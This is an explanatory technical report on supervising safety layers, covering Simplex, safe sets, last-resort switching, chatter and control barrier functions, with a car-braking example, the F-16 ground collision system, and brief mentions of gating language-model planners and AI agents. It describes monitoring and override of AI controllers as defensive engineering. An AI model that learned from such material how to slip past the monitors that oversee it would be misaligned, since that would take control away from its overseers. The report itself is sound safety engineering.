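# How a supervising safety layer should override AI and human outputs: completely or by degrees

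## What a supervising safety layer is and how it can intervene

A supervising safety layer is a separate system that checks each output of a human operator or an AI model and can alter or replace that output before it takes effect. Engineers have built such layers for cars, aircraft, spacecraft, robot arms and walking robots. Different fields invented the idea independently, so it has many names: run time assurance in aviation, safety filter in robotics, shield in machine learning. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) also lists emergency braking, sandboxing and conflict resolution.

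In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice called "altitude, altitude" and later "pull up", and an instructor in another aircraft shouted at him three times over the radio, but he was unconscious and could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS was a safety layer because it had something safe to do and the power to do it, while the voice and the radio were only alarms. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, saying that run time assurance needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, so an alarm alone does not qualify.

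### One cycle of the loop

The layer works in a loop that may run many times a second. The operator or model proposes a primary output, such as a pedal position, a steering angle or a line of text. The monitor, which checks for danger, uses this proposal and the current state of the machine and its surroundings to determine whether anything could still prevent harm if the proposal went through. An intervention rule then turns the monitor's result into the output that goes to the brakes, the rudder or the screen. If the monitor detects no danger, the proposal passes unchanged. Otherwise the rule uses the safe fallback, a second output designed for safety rather than performance. The output takes effect, the sensors measure the new state, and the next cycle starts.

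Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, found these parts in a wide range of methods that had been developed separately. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, still divide the layer this way. The fallback matters even in cycles when it doesn't act, because in many designs the monitor passes a proposal only if the fallback could still keep the system safe by taking over one cycle later.

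*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback need not do what the primary controller does. It only has to keep or restore safety, by means simple enough to verify. In the F-16, the fallback is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. Some fallbacks continue the task in a simpler way after the primary controller misbehaves, but Auto GCAS only steers the aircraft clear of the ground and then returns control to the pilot.

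The loop is the same whether the supervised party is a person or a machine. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes a gate that admits, modifies or rejects the actions of a learned policy or a language-model planner. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) extends the idea to conversation, with an example in which a filter changes an AI assistant's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user sees it.

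### Why engineers add a layer

Nobody can prove that a pilot will stay conscious, and engineers can seldom prove much about a large neural network. Testing does not make up for this lack of proof. Civil aviation rules demand strict evidence of safety for any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log that many hours.

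A safety layer lets engineers show that a system is safe by verifying the layer, which is smaller than the primary controller. One team can build the primary controller for performance while another builds and verifies the layer, which deals only with safety. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the second team's work does not get harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and does not have to be repeated when that controller changes. This matters a great deal for AI models because developers retrain them often.

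In an idealised case, the separation does not reduce performance. Hsu and colleagues consider a perfect filter, which replaces an action only if it would leave no way of staying safe for ever. Behind such a filter, a controller designed with no regard for safety can match the best safe controller. But nobody can compute the perfect filter for most robots of practical interest, so real layers also replace some harmless actions. How many they replace depends on the design.

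There are other reasons for caution. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* argues that nobody had stated precisely when the safety case depends on the gate alone, and that one widely used certification method breaks the gate's separation from the system it supervises. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that a filter that reads the same corrupted camera stream as the planner can fail together with it. Someone also has to check the layer itself. Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding one where a simple controller would do the job or where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively, since every layer adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for attackers. They also say that engineers need some confidence in the primary controller before they put it behind a filter.

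### Three meanings of "graded"

People who argue about whether an override should be "binary" or "graded" are often arguing about different things.

One way overrides differ is in how much of the output the layer changes. A binary override either passes the primary output unchanged or replaces it completely. A graded override can change it partly, by choosing the permitted output closest to the primary one or by averaging the primary output with the fallback.

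Interventions also differ in timing. The layer may act at once or in stages, for example with a warning, then light braking, then full braking. Finally, interventions differ in authority, meaning whether the operator can overrule them. Soft protection resists the operator but gives way if the operator insists, and hard protection does not give way.

The 2016 dive shows how easily these can be confused. The override was complete in amount, because the recovery manoeuvre replaced the pilot's input altogether. It came at the end of a staged sequence, after a warning and a command that did not change how the jet flew, so anyone listening in the cockpit would have called the response graded. The override was also soft, because under the Auto GCAS requirements the pilot must be able to interrupt a manoeuvre and to turn the system off.

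Other systems combine the answers differently.

| Amount changed | Timing | Authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | At once | Hard | An interlock keeps a lift's doors shut while the lift moves. |
| All | In stages | Hard | US stock exchanges halt trading at three successive levels of loss in the S&P 500 index, whatever traders want. |
| All | In stages | Soft | The F-16's cockpit warns the pilot, then Auto GCAS flies the recovery, which a conscious pilot can interrupt. |
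| Part | At once | Hard | The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory open to remote users, adjusts their robots' commands just enough to prevent collisions. |
| Part | At once | Soft | A lane-keeping system adds a pull to the steering wheel that the driver can overpower. |
| Part | In stages | Soft | A car brakes lightly and then harder, and the driver can cancel the braking with the accelerator. |

The choice in one column does not determine the choice in another. A designer can let drivers keep the last word and still have the layer replace their commands completely, or can limit it to the smallest possible corrections and still make them impossible to refuse. The Robotarium takes the second approach because its operators cannot inspect all the code that strangers send in, and they want each experiment to stay as close to the user's intention as safety allows.

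Complete replacement is in one sense an extreme case of mixing. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) observe in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* that a mix giving all the weight to one side or the other is a switch. Some outputs, though, have nothing in between. If a wheelchair user's command is "up" and the safe command is "right", no single command of the same kind lies halfway. They handle this by choosing commands at random, with the mix shifting the probability of each. A language model's refusal is also a complete replacement of the answer.

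A safety layer can also override in part by taking over some controls and not others. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes arrangements in which a person positions a robot hand while the machine handles its orientation or grip. Similarly, an emergency brake can take full control of the pedals while leaving the steering to the driver.

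### The safe set and the safety margin

Under any intervention rule, the monitor needs a test for danger, and the obvious test triggers too late. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) straight towards an obstacle, and able to brake at 8 m/s², takes 2.5 seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is 10 m/s, so it needs 25 m. At speed v, it needs v²/(2·8) = v²/16 metres.

Suppose the obstacle is 20 m away. Even with the brakes fully on, the car will hit it at about 9 m/s. A monitor that checks only for collisions detects no problem, because the car has not hit anything yet. Actions that break no rule now can lead to states where failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

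Control engineers therefore distinguish two sets of situations. The constraint set contains every situation in which nothing bad has happened yet. The safe set is smaller and contains only those from which the safe fallback can still prevent harm. The car at 20 m is in the constraint set but not in the safe set.

The safety margin h is a number that tells the monitor where the car stands. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. With d for the distance to the obstacle in metres,

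h = d − v²/16.

At 20 m/s, the margin is 15 m when the obstacle is 40 m away, zero at 25 m, and −5 m at 20 m. A positive margin is the gap that would remain if the car made an emergency stop now. Hobbs and colleagues work through the same problem in simplified units, with a maximum deceleration of 1, and get 2d − v², which is twice the gap left after stopping.

What makes the safe set useful is invariance: once inside, always inside. The car shows where this comes from. If it brakes at b m/s², the distance shrinks at rate v and the stopping distance shrinks at rate v·b/8, so the margin changes at the rate

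dh/dt = −v·(1 − b/8).

At a steady 20 m/s, the margin falls by 20 m every second. Half braking (b = 4) slows the fall to 10 m per second. Full braking keeps the margin constant until the car stops, so a car that starts inside the safe set stays inside it.

The driver may do something else, so the literature distinguishes two kinds of invariance. Wang and colleagues define a set as control-invariant if, from every point in it, some available control keeps the system inside forever. The set is forward-invariant under a particular controller if that controller keeps the system inside forever from every starting point in the set. The car's safe set is control-invariant because the car has brakes, but it is not forward-invariant under an inattentive driver. The safety layer's job is to make the set forward-invariant under the combined control of driver and layer.

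Nagumo's 1942 theorem lets the designer check invariance without examining every possible future. If the margin is suitably smooth, the designer only has to show that at every point on the edge, where h = 0, some available control stops the margin from falling. For the car, full braking does this.

Say the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, and the car is 27 m from the obstacle with the driver holding 20 m/s. At that speed, the car would be 25 m away at the next cycle, with a margin of zero. The fallback would still work from there, so the layer approves the driver's proposal. At the next cycle the driver proposes the same speed again, which would bring the car to 23 m and the margin to −2 m, so the layer rejects it and brakes. Braking must succeed, because the monitor checked one cycle earlier that the fallback would work from 25 m. Hsu and colleagues describe the same recursion for safety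 layers in general: if the fallback can keep the system safe at the start, and every approved step preserves that ability, the ability is never lost.

The car in this calculation stops with no gap, so real systems add a buffer. They also need one because the guarantee holds only if the model's assumptions match the road. On a wet surface that allows braking at only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop. At 40 m, a monitor that still assumes 8 m/s² will report ample margin even though the car can't stop in time.

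### When stopping is not safe

Stopping works as the fallback here because a stopped car can stay where it is indefinitely, and in the example nothing is coming up behind it. Without an end state in which the car can safely remain, the fallback would only postpone the danger.

An aeroplane cannot stop safely in the air because its wings need airspeed to hold it up. Designers of safety layers for fixed-wing aircraft therefore use safe holding circles as the end state, which the aircraft can fly for as long as its fuel lasts. Designers of spacecraft use safe orbits. Some tasks don't allow stopping even on the ground. Wang and colleagues use a small race-track vehicle that must not go slower than 0.1 m/s. Their fallback slows it almost to that speed and steers it away from the edge of the track.

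It is usually easy to find some safe set, but hard to find one large enough for the machine to do its work. A robot that never moves will not run into anything in a static room, but Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may be unhappy with it. They also describe early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp when they could not find a safe way to merge onto a moderately busy motorway.

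### Computing the safe set or simulating the fallback

Designers can compute a safe set beforehand and store it, or have the layer determine it at run time by simulating the fallback.

For the car, the computation takes one line of algebra, but most systems have no such formula. A computer has to work out the margin on a grid of possible states, starting from the failure states and working back to the states from which no control avoids them. Up to numerical error, this method finds the largest possible safe set, which contains every state from which some control could keep the system safe. However, the grid grows rapidly with each added state variable. The race-track vehicle has five (two for position, then heading, speed and turn rate), and the grid that Wang and colleagues use for it has about 159 million points. A sixth variable with 50 values would raise that to 8 billion. They put the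 practical limit at about six variables on standard hardware. Hsu and colleagues gave the same figure three years earlier, so faster computers have not raised the limit much.

The layer can avoid the grid by simulating the fallback. At each cycle it takes the state that the proposal would lead to and simulates the fallback from there. The state passes if the simulated system breaks no constraint on the way and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe forever. For the car, the layer simulates full braking from 26 m and finds that the car stops after 25 m, with 1 m to spare, so the state passes. From 24 m the simulated car hits the obstacle, so the state fails. The safe set is defined only implicitly, as the states that would pass this check.

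The simulation has to run long enough to reach a safe end state. A car at 20 m/s needs 2.5 seconds to stop. If the layer looks only 2 seconds ahead, the simulated car is still moving at 4 m/s at the end, so the layer rejects the state even when the road is clear for a kilometre. A longer horizon enlarges the safe set but gives errors in the model more time to grow. Hobbs and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between work done beforehand and work done at run time, because verifying a larger end set in advance allows a shorter simulation. Simulation is also easier to update when conditions change, because a new obstacle or a heavier load requires new model inputs rather than a new grid. Auto GCAS uses this approach, projecting the aircraft's recovery path and comparing it with a stored terrain profile plus a buffer.

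*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) traces a drawback of checking the fallback through three well-known designs. The monitor tests whether the fallback would succeed, not whether the primary output is dangerous. Suppose the car is 20 m from the obstacle, the next lane is empty, and the driver has already begun to steer into it. The driver may well get round safely, but full braking in a straight line would fail from here, so a layer with no other fallback treats the state as unsafe. It would have braked at 25 m, interrupting a manoeuvre that needed no help. A fallback that can also swerve would enlarge the safe set and reduce these unnecessary interventions, but someone would have to verify the swerve as well.

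The same comparison also shows that the way a safety layer checks an output does not determine how it intervenes. Model predictive shielding and gatekeeper simulate the fallback and then switch, so either the primary controller or the fallback has full control. The third design, the backup control barrier function, also simulates the fallback, but uses the result only to determine which outputs are permissible. It then picks the permissible output closest to the primary controller's, so the fallback may never take control.

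## Replacing the output completely

Binary override takes one line to write down. In each cycle the layer takes the current state x and the primary output u, and uses a model F of the machine to predict the next state, F(x, u). Then

output = u if h(F(x, u)) ≥ 0, and the fallback's command if not.

Hobbs and colleagues call the prediction a probe step. The layer tests the state that a proposal leads to, so nobody has to define a good proposal. The same rule can therefore check proposals from a pilot, a neural network or, with a suitable monitor, an AI agent that issues commands to a computer.

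At 20 m/s, with a check every 0.1 seconds, the car's brakes come on between 27 m and 25 m from the obstacle, depending on when the checks happen. The calculations below use 25 m as the switching point.

### Simplex: a trusted controller behind a better one

Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this design, called Simplex, in the 1990s to address the problem of upgrading software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a way to raise yield and quality and shown that it worked on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to change that code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

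Running several copies that vote, the usual protection against computer failure, does not help when engineers upgrade the software. If they upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it however good the new software is, and if they upgrade two, a bug in the new software wins the vote. Sha and his colleagues wanted controllers that could disagree and still both be acceptable, in the way that an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep a passenger alive. An old, trusted controller could then stand by while a new one ran the system, and take over if the new one broke the safety requirements. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller balances it, and invited the audience to insert bugs into the control software while it ran. They reported that the audience could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

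Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast one rearrange the list, but not add, change or delete items, and then check in a single pass that the items are in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

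A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is right. Simplex only checks whether the trusted controller can handle the state that follows. The layer rejects the command if the controller might not be able to, and otherwise accepts it. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example in service. It has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. Sha also counts people among the components that nobody can verify, such as a surgical patient who presses a button for more morphine, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

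Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, treats Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first standard for run time assurance in unmanned aircraft, from the standards body ASTM, followed the Simplex design, and the second edition allowed other kinds of filter.

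### Waiting until the last resort

A designer who wants to interfere as rarely as possible needs the largest safe set there is. Control engineers describe it with a safety value function V. For the car, V is the smallest gap to the obstacle that will ever occur if the best possible control takes over now:

V(x) = max over all controls of (min over all future times of the distance).

On a straight road with no room to steer, the best control is full braking, and the gap is smallest after stopping. V is therefore the margin we already have, d − v²/16. Last-resort switching leaves the operator in full control while V is above zero and gives the fallback control when V reaches zero.

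No rule that guarantees safety can wait longer, because once V is negative every possible control ends in a collision. A rule that acts sooner takes control away in states where the fallback could still have succeeded later. The driver therefore has all the freedom that safety permits until the switch, but none afterward, because the fallback's command does not depend on the driver's. The fallback brakes at 8 m/s² whether the driver is asleep or already braking at 7 m/s².

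The long wait makes the intervention violent. At 50 m, braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped the car. At 25 m it takes twice that, and the braking jumps from nothing to the maximum in one cycle. Hobbs and colleagues list what such jumps can do to real machines: they wear out actuators, interrupt on-board equipment and make the ride unpleasant for passengers. (The next section describes a racing study that compares last-resort switching with a gentler rule.)

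Waiting also leaves no room for error. If the brakes deliver 7 m/s² instead of the 8 m/s² used in the monitor's calculation, a car that starts braking 25 m from the obstacle hits it at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h.

With more than one fallback, the layer can wait until only one of them would still work. Suppose a swerve into an empty lane clears the obstacle in one second, which takes 20 m of road at 20 m/s. Once the car is closer than 25 m, braking can no longer stop it in time, but the swerve would still work, so the layer can leave the driver in control for another 5 m. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a popular approach in aviation. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, for example, evaluates nine manoeuvres.

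### Allowing for delay

All of this assumes that the brakes act the moment they are needed. Suppose that detecting the danger and building up brake pressure take half a second. The car covers 10 m in that time, so the layer has to switch at 35 m:

switching distance = v·(delay) + v²/16 = 20 × 0.5 + 25 = 35 m.

If the designer forgets the delay, the brakes take effect only 15 m from the obstacle and the car hits it at nearly 13 m/s. Switching at 35 m is enough only if the driver holds a steady speed during the half-second delay. A driver who accelerates at 3 m/s² reaches 21.5 m/s before the brakes act, so the layer would need to switch at about 39 m. A monitor with no information about the operator must be designed for the worst the operator could do before the fallback takes effect.

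The time between checks also adds delay. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to verify a Simplex layer that brakes a vehicle before it hits a wall. They found how long the monitor could safely go between checks only while working through the proof. Their vehicle starts from rest and can accelerate as hard as it can brake, so at full acceleration the layer must start braking by the halfway point, and a little earlier to allow for the time between checks.

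In a second paper, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues consider a fixed-wing drone that must stay inside a circular airspace. An unverified controller flies the drone in an inner circle. When the drone leaves that circle, it enters a warning ring, where the fallback turns it round and flies it back towards the centre. The ring must be as wide as the distance the drone can cover between checks plus twice its turning radius. At 50 m/s, with one check a second and a turning radius of 200 m, that comes to 450 m. Slagel, White and colleagues call this bound generous, but a wider ring leaves less airspace for the unverified controller to use.

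The braking proof also causes needless overrides. Its switching condition tests position and speed separately, so a vehicle that creeps past the halfway point triggers the brakes even if it could stop within a hand's breadth. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, point out that verification tools tend to underestimate the safe set, and that leaving out safe states causes needless switches. They propose enlarging the set while the system runs. When the primary controller proposes a step outside the proven set, the fallback takes over, but the layer also analyses whether the fallback could have kept the system safe from the rejected state. If so, it adds that state, and all the states the fallback would pass through from there, and allows the same proposal next time. If not, it tries to construct a short sequence of commands that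 leads back into the proven set. A primary controller that keeps visiting the same places should therefore be overridden needlessly less often over time.

### Giving control back

Once the fallback has control, the layer needs a rule for returning it. The obvious rule is to keep running the same test and return control as soon as a proposal passes. Hobbs and colleagues call this an unlatched design, and it can make the output switch rapidly between the proposals and the fallback.

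Suppose the monitor assumes braking at 8 m/s² as a precaution, but the road is dry and the brakes deliver 10. The driver has not noticed the obstacle and keeps trying to hold whatever speed the car has. If we ignore the half-second delay, the layer brakes at 25 m, and the margin grows because the car slows faster than assumed. After four cycles the car is down to 16 m/s and the margin is up to 1.8 m. Holding that speed for one cycle would use only 1.6 m, so the layer accepts the driver's proposal and releases the brakes. That leaves a margin of 0.2 m, so the layer rejects the next proposal and brakes again. By this calculation, the layer applies full braking seven times and releases it six times in the 2.6 seconds before the car stops.

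Engineers call this chatter. One fix is hysteresis, which means setting a separate, higher threshold for returning control. If the layer returns control only at a margin of 3 m or more, the first braking lasts 0.8 seconds and slows the car to 12 m/s. The driver then has control for 0.2 seconds before the second braking stops the car. Another fix is a minimum holding time. If each braking has to last at least one second, the brakes also come on just twice.

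| Rule for returning control | Brake applications before the car stops |
|---|---|
| As soon as a proposal passes | 7 |
| Only at a margin of 3 m or more | 2 |
| Only after one second of braking | 2 |

The cures have different weaknesses. With the 3 m threshold, the car stops 2.6 m from the obstacle. The margin can't grow any further, so the layer will hold the car there until something else releases it. A timer always runs out, but the car may still be unsafe when it does, so the layer still has to test the next proposal. The drone paper by Slagel and colleagues has a proof rule that would reveal that the car could get stuck. It requires the designer to show that, wherever the fallback takes over, it can restore the condition under which the primary controller may run.

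A latched design goes further and keeps the fallback in control until a release condition holds, whatever the primary controller outputs. Hobbs and colleagues mention several such conditions, including a fixed time on the recovery path, a set end position and a human operator's decision after investigating the problem. Some systems need a supervised restart of the computer. For the car, holding the brakes until it stops seems clearly right, since the driver gains nothing from two tenths of a second of control at 12 m/s. A long latch is more dangerous in an aircraft, because the pilot may need the controls again as soon as the aircraft has passed the ridge. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, complain that existing fallback designs set no real-time deadline for getting the system back on course. Without a deadline,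 a latch that waits for recovery could last a long time.

In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback kept control permanently once it took over. That suits a faulty software upgrade, which engineers can repair before they try again, but it works poorly for a neural network that only occasionally makes a bad proposal. Neural Simplex, a version for neural-network controllers, can also switch control back from the fallback to the network. It retrains the network while the system runs, so that the network makes fewer unsafe proposals. The designers tested it on a ground rover crossing a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas.

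### Checking the fallback at run time

Neural Simplex still needs a fallback that engineers have verified in advance. Engineers have a standard way to construct one for linear systems with linear constraints, but not for most other systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement. The primary controller and the fallback may both be wrong, and safety depends on a checker that always has a tested plan stored.

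In each cycle the primary controller proposes a command. The fallback then writes a plan that begins with that command and continues with commands of its own. The checker simulates the plan to see whether it stays safe throughout and ends in a state that will remain safe forever. If it does, the checker replaces the old plan with the new one and carries out its first command, which is the primary controller's. Otherwise, the checker discards the new plan and carries out the next command of the old one.

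For the car at 27 m, the plan is to hold speed for one cycle and then brake fully. In simulation the car stops just at the obstacle, so the plan passes and the layer lets the driver's command through. At 25 m the same plan ends in a simulated collision, so the layer carries out the rest of the stored plan, which is to brake. Ordinary Simplex would do the same in both cases, but the two designs differ when the fallback is faulty. If the fallback outputs a command to coast when it should brake, or fails and outputs nothing, the layer can still use the stored plan, which the checker has already tested.

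The paper proves two theorems. Under the safety theorem, the system stays safe whatever the primary controller and the fallback do, provided it starts with a safe plan and the checker never accepts an unsafe one. The proof is by induction: the first stored plan is safe, and only another safe plan can replace it. A checker that rejects everything would also satisfy this theorem, but the stronger conditions of the transparency theorem exclude it. Under that theorem, the primary controller's command goes through in every cycle if every command it issues leaves some safe continuation, the fallback always finds a safe continuation when one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan.

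The safety theorem is the more useful of the two in practice, since real planners do not always find a safe continuation. But it relies on a large assumption, that the model of the system is accurate. The authors correctly reply that verification in advance needs such a model too, but this means Black-Box Simplex offers no more protection than it does against a wet road that the model treats as dry.

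Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, extend the work and report the aircraft tests in more detail. In simulation, they spaced F-16s evenly round a circle and had each one fly straight across, so that all of them would meet in the middle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that compress the logic of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were unreliable because ACAS Xu was developed from encounters between two aircraft. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other. Anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision.

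With fifteen aircraft on a circle 90,000 feet across, the networks alone again let aircraft collide. With the checker, the same networks and the same unsafe primary controller kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart; the required minimum was 1,500. The aircraft fell into a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. The checker also made routes more direct in a test with four aircraft. The networks alone were safe in that test, but they kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart and sent them on long detours. With the checker, the closest approach was 1,600 feet and the paths were much straighter.

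These results come from a simulator with no wind or sensor error, and computing speed could be a problem outside it. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. The layer chooses new commands every two seconds, so one processor simulating fifteen aircraft in turn could look only about seven seconds ahead. A real system would need parallel processors or faster code.

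The same team also found chatter on a larger scale. They had up to sixteen simulated robots cross a circle, and when any plan failed, all the robots switched to the stored plan, which steered them out of the circle. The primary controller then regained control, drove them back in and triggered another switch. The team compares this to a livelock, in which programs keep reacting to one another without making progress. With thirteen robots, none reached its target. The team then changed the rule so that the checker moved robots to the stored plan one at a time until the combined plan was safe. With this rule, 94% of robots reached their targets in the thirteen-robot case and 59% in the sixteen-robot case. The team calls this command blending, but each robot still follows either the new plan or the stored one in full, so the override remains binary and covers fewer robots.

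### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which saved the unconscious student pilot described at the start of this report, is a last-resort switch in daily use. It uses GPS to locate the jet on its terrain map. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says the recovery starts "at the last instant". The system then rolls the jet, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot once the jet is certain to clear the terrain, so it is a latched design with a short latch. Pilots learn the same manoeuvre in training, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity helped pilots accept the system.

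A 1995 study examined how late an automatic recovery should begin so that it does not interfere with the pilot. Pilots flew at the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled out when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured the time available, which is zero if the recovery would just scrape the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so an automatic recovery that begins with less time available should not interfere. The system therefore has 1.5 seconds in which to begin the recovery before it is too late to avoid the ground.

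Its designers ranked their requirements in an order that looks upside down for a collision avoidance system:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the jet is too slow or its nose too high relative to the airflow, or when a supporting subsystem has failed.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must not act during landings, and it must tell the pilot when a recovery starts and ends.
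3. **Prevent collisions.**

The reason for this order is that a recovery replaces everything the pilot is doing, so a mistaken one can be as deadly as the danger it is meant to prevent. If a navigation sensor is faulty, the system might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers accepted that the system would not rescue a jet with a failed sensor, because otherwise it could cause crashes itself.

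The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, or switch the system off. The pilot can also choose between a normal protection level and one with smaller buffers for low flying, which protects less but interrupts less. Hobbs and colleagues say the off switch helped win pilots' trust. But because pilots can switch the system off, unneeded interventions can indirectly lead to deaths. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, and they would then have no protection in a real dive.

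According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The count is undated and may have risen. AFRL also attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and says the system can prevent 98% of such accidents. The system has been in service on the F-35 since 2019.

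## Changing the output as little as safety requires

Last-resort switching discards the primary output when it intervenes, even if that output was nearly right. Minimal modification keeps as much of the primary output as safety allows. In each cycle, the layer works out which outputs it can permit. If the primary output is one of them, the layer passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the layer substitutes the permitted output closest to it.

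For this to be gentler than a switch, the range of permitted outputs has to narrow gradually as the danger approaches. The usual method is to limit how fast the safety margin may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −γh.

The designer chooses the constant γ (gamma). At γ = 0.5 per second, a margin of 40 m may shrink by up to 20 m per second, and a margin of 10 m by up to 5 m per second. A margin of zero may not shrink at all, so it never becomes negative. If every state has an available output that satisfies the rule, engineers call h a control barrier function.

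Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed this condition to replace a stricter one, under which the margin could never shrink, however large it was. Under the stricter condition, the layer would have to brake fully for an obstacle a kilometre away, because only full braking stops the car's margin from shrinking. They also showed that the newer condition is no stricter than necessary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) state this result in a later survey, *Control Barrier Functions*: if any controller can keep a system inside a bounded safe set, then the margin satisfies a rule of this kind, possibly with another increasing function of h in place of γh.

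### Deriving the limit for the car

Let u be the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The margin h = d − v²/16 then changes at the rate worked out earlier, with u in place of −b:

dh/dt = −v(1 + u/8).

The rule requires this to be at least −γh. Dividing by −v reverses the inequality and gives 1 + u/8 ≤ γh/v, or

u ≤ 8(γh/v − 1).

The layer compares the driver's acceleration with this limit and outputs the lower of the two. At 20 m/s the limit works out as follows:

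| Distance | Margin h | Limit on u with γ = 0.5 | Limit on u with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | 0 m/s² | 24 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | −4 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| 35 m | 10 m | −6 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 30 m | 5 m | −7 m/s² | −4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8 m/s² | −8 m/s² |

With γ = 0.5, the layer first intervenes at 65 m if the driver holds 20 m/s. At 45 m, it increases braking of 1 m/s² to 4 m/s² but leaves braking of 5 m/s² unchanged. With γ = 2, it does not intervene until 35 m if the driver holds speed, but the minimum braking it requires then rises from zero to full within 10 m.

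These limits apply to a car still travelling at 20 m/s at the distance shown, perhaps because the obstacle has only just come into view. If the layer has been intervening since 65 m, the car has already slowed by the time it reaches 45 m and needs less braking there. The next table is for a driver who keeps trying to hold the car's current speed.

| Rule | Braking starts at | Braking one second later | Hardest braking |
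|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal modification, γ = 0.5 | 65 m | 2.7 m/s² | 4.6 m/s² |
| Minimal modification, γ = 2 | 35 m | 6.6 m/s² | 7.8 m/s² |
| Last-resort switching | 25 m | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

As γ grows, the rule approaches last-resort switching. A small γ makes the ride gentler, but the car creeps for a long time. With γ = 0.5, it is still rolling at about 1 m/s after six seconds, 2 m from the obstacle. A small γ also makes the layer override people who were about to do the right thing. Suppose a driver plans to start braking 52 m from the obstacle, at a steady 4 m/s², and stop 2 m short of it. The layer never overrides this driver with γ = 2, but with γ = 0.5 it intervenes 13 m before the driver would have braked.

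The layer also avoids chatter because the braking builds up continuously. Ames and colleagues contrast their 2016 design with an older method that acted only at the edge of the safe set, where the output jumped and could chatter.

### More than one control

With a single pedal, it is obvious which permitted output is closest. With steering, throttle and brake together, the layer has to solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle:

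minimise |u − u_primary|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh.

If each control affects the rate of change of h in proportion, this is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably. Engineers call such a layer an active set invariance filter. Abate and Coogan (2020), in *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances*, define it as a filter that keeps the system safe and returns the primary controller's output whenever that output is safe.

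The designer has to define "closest" by choosing how the program weighs degrees of steering against metres per second squared of braking. If it gives steering changes little weight, the layer will swerve where it might have braked. Each additional danger adds a constraint to the program. For example, in one simulation in the survey by Ames and colleagues, a two-legged robot crosses a row of stepping stones. Two margins keep its swinging foot inside one imaginary circle and outside another, which guides the foot onto the next stone.

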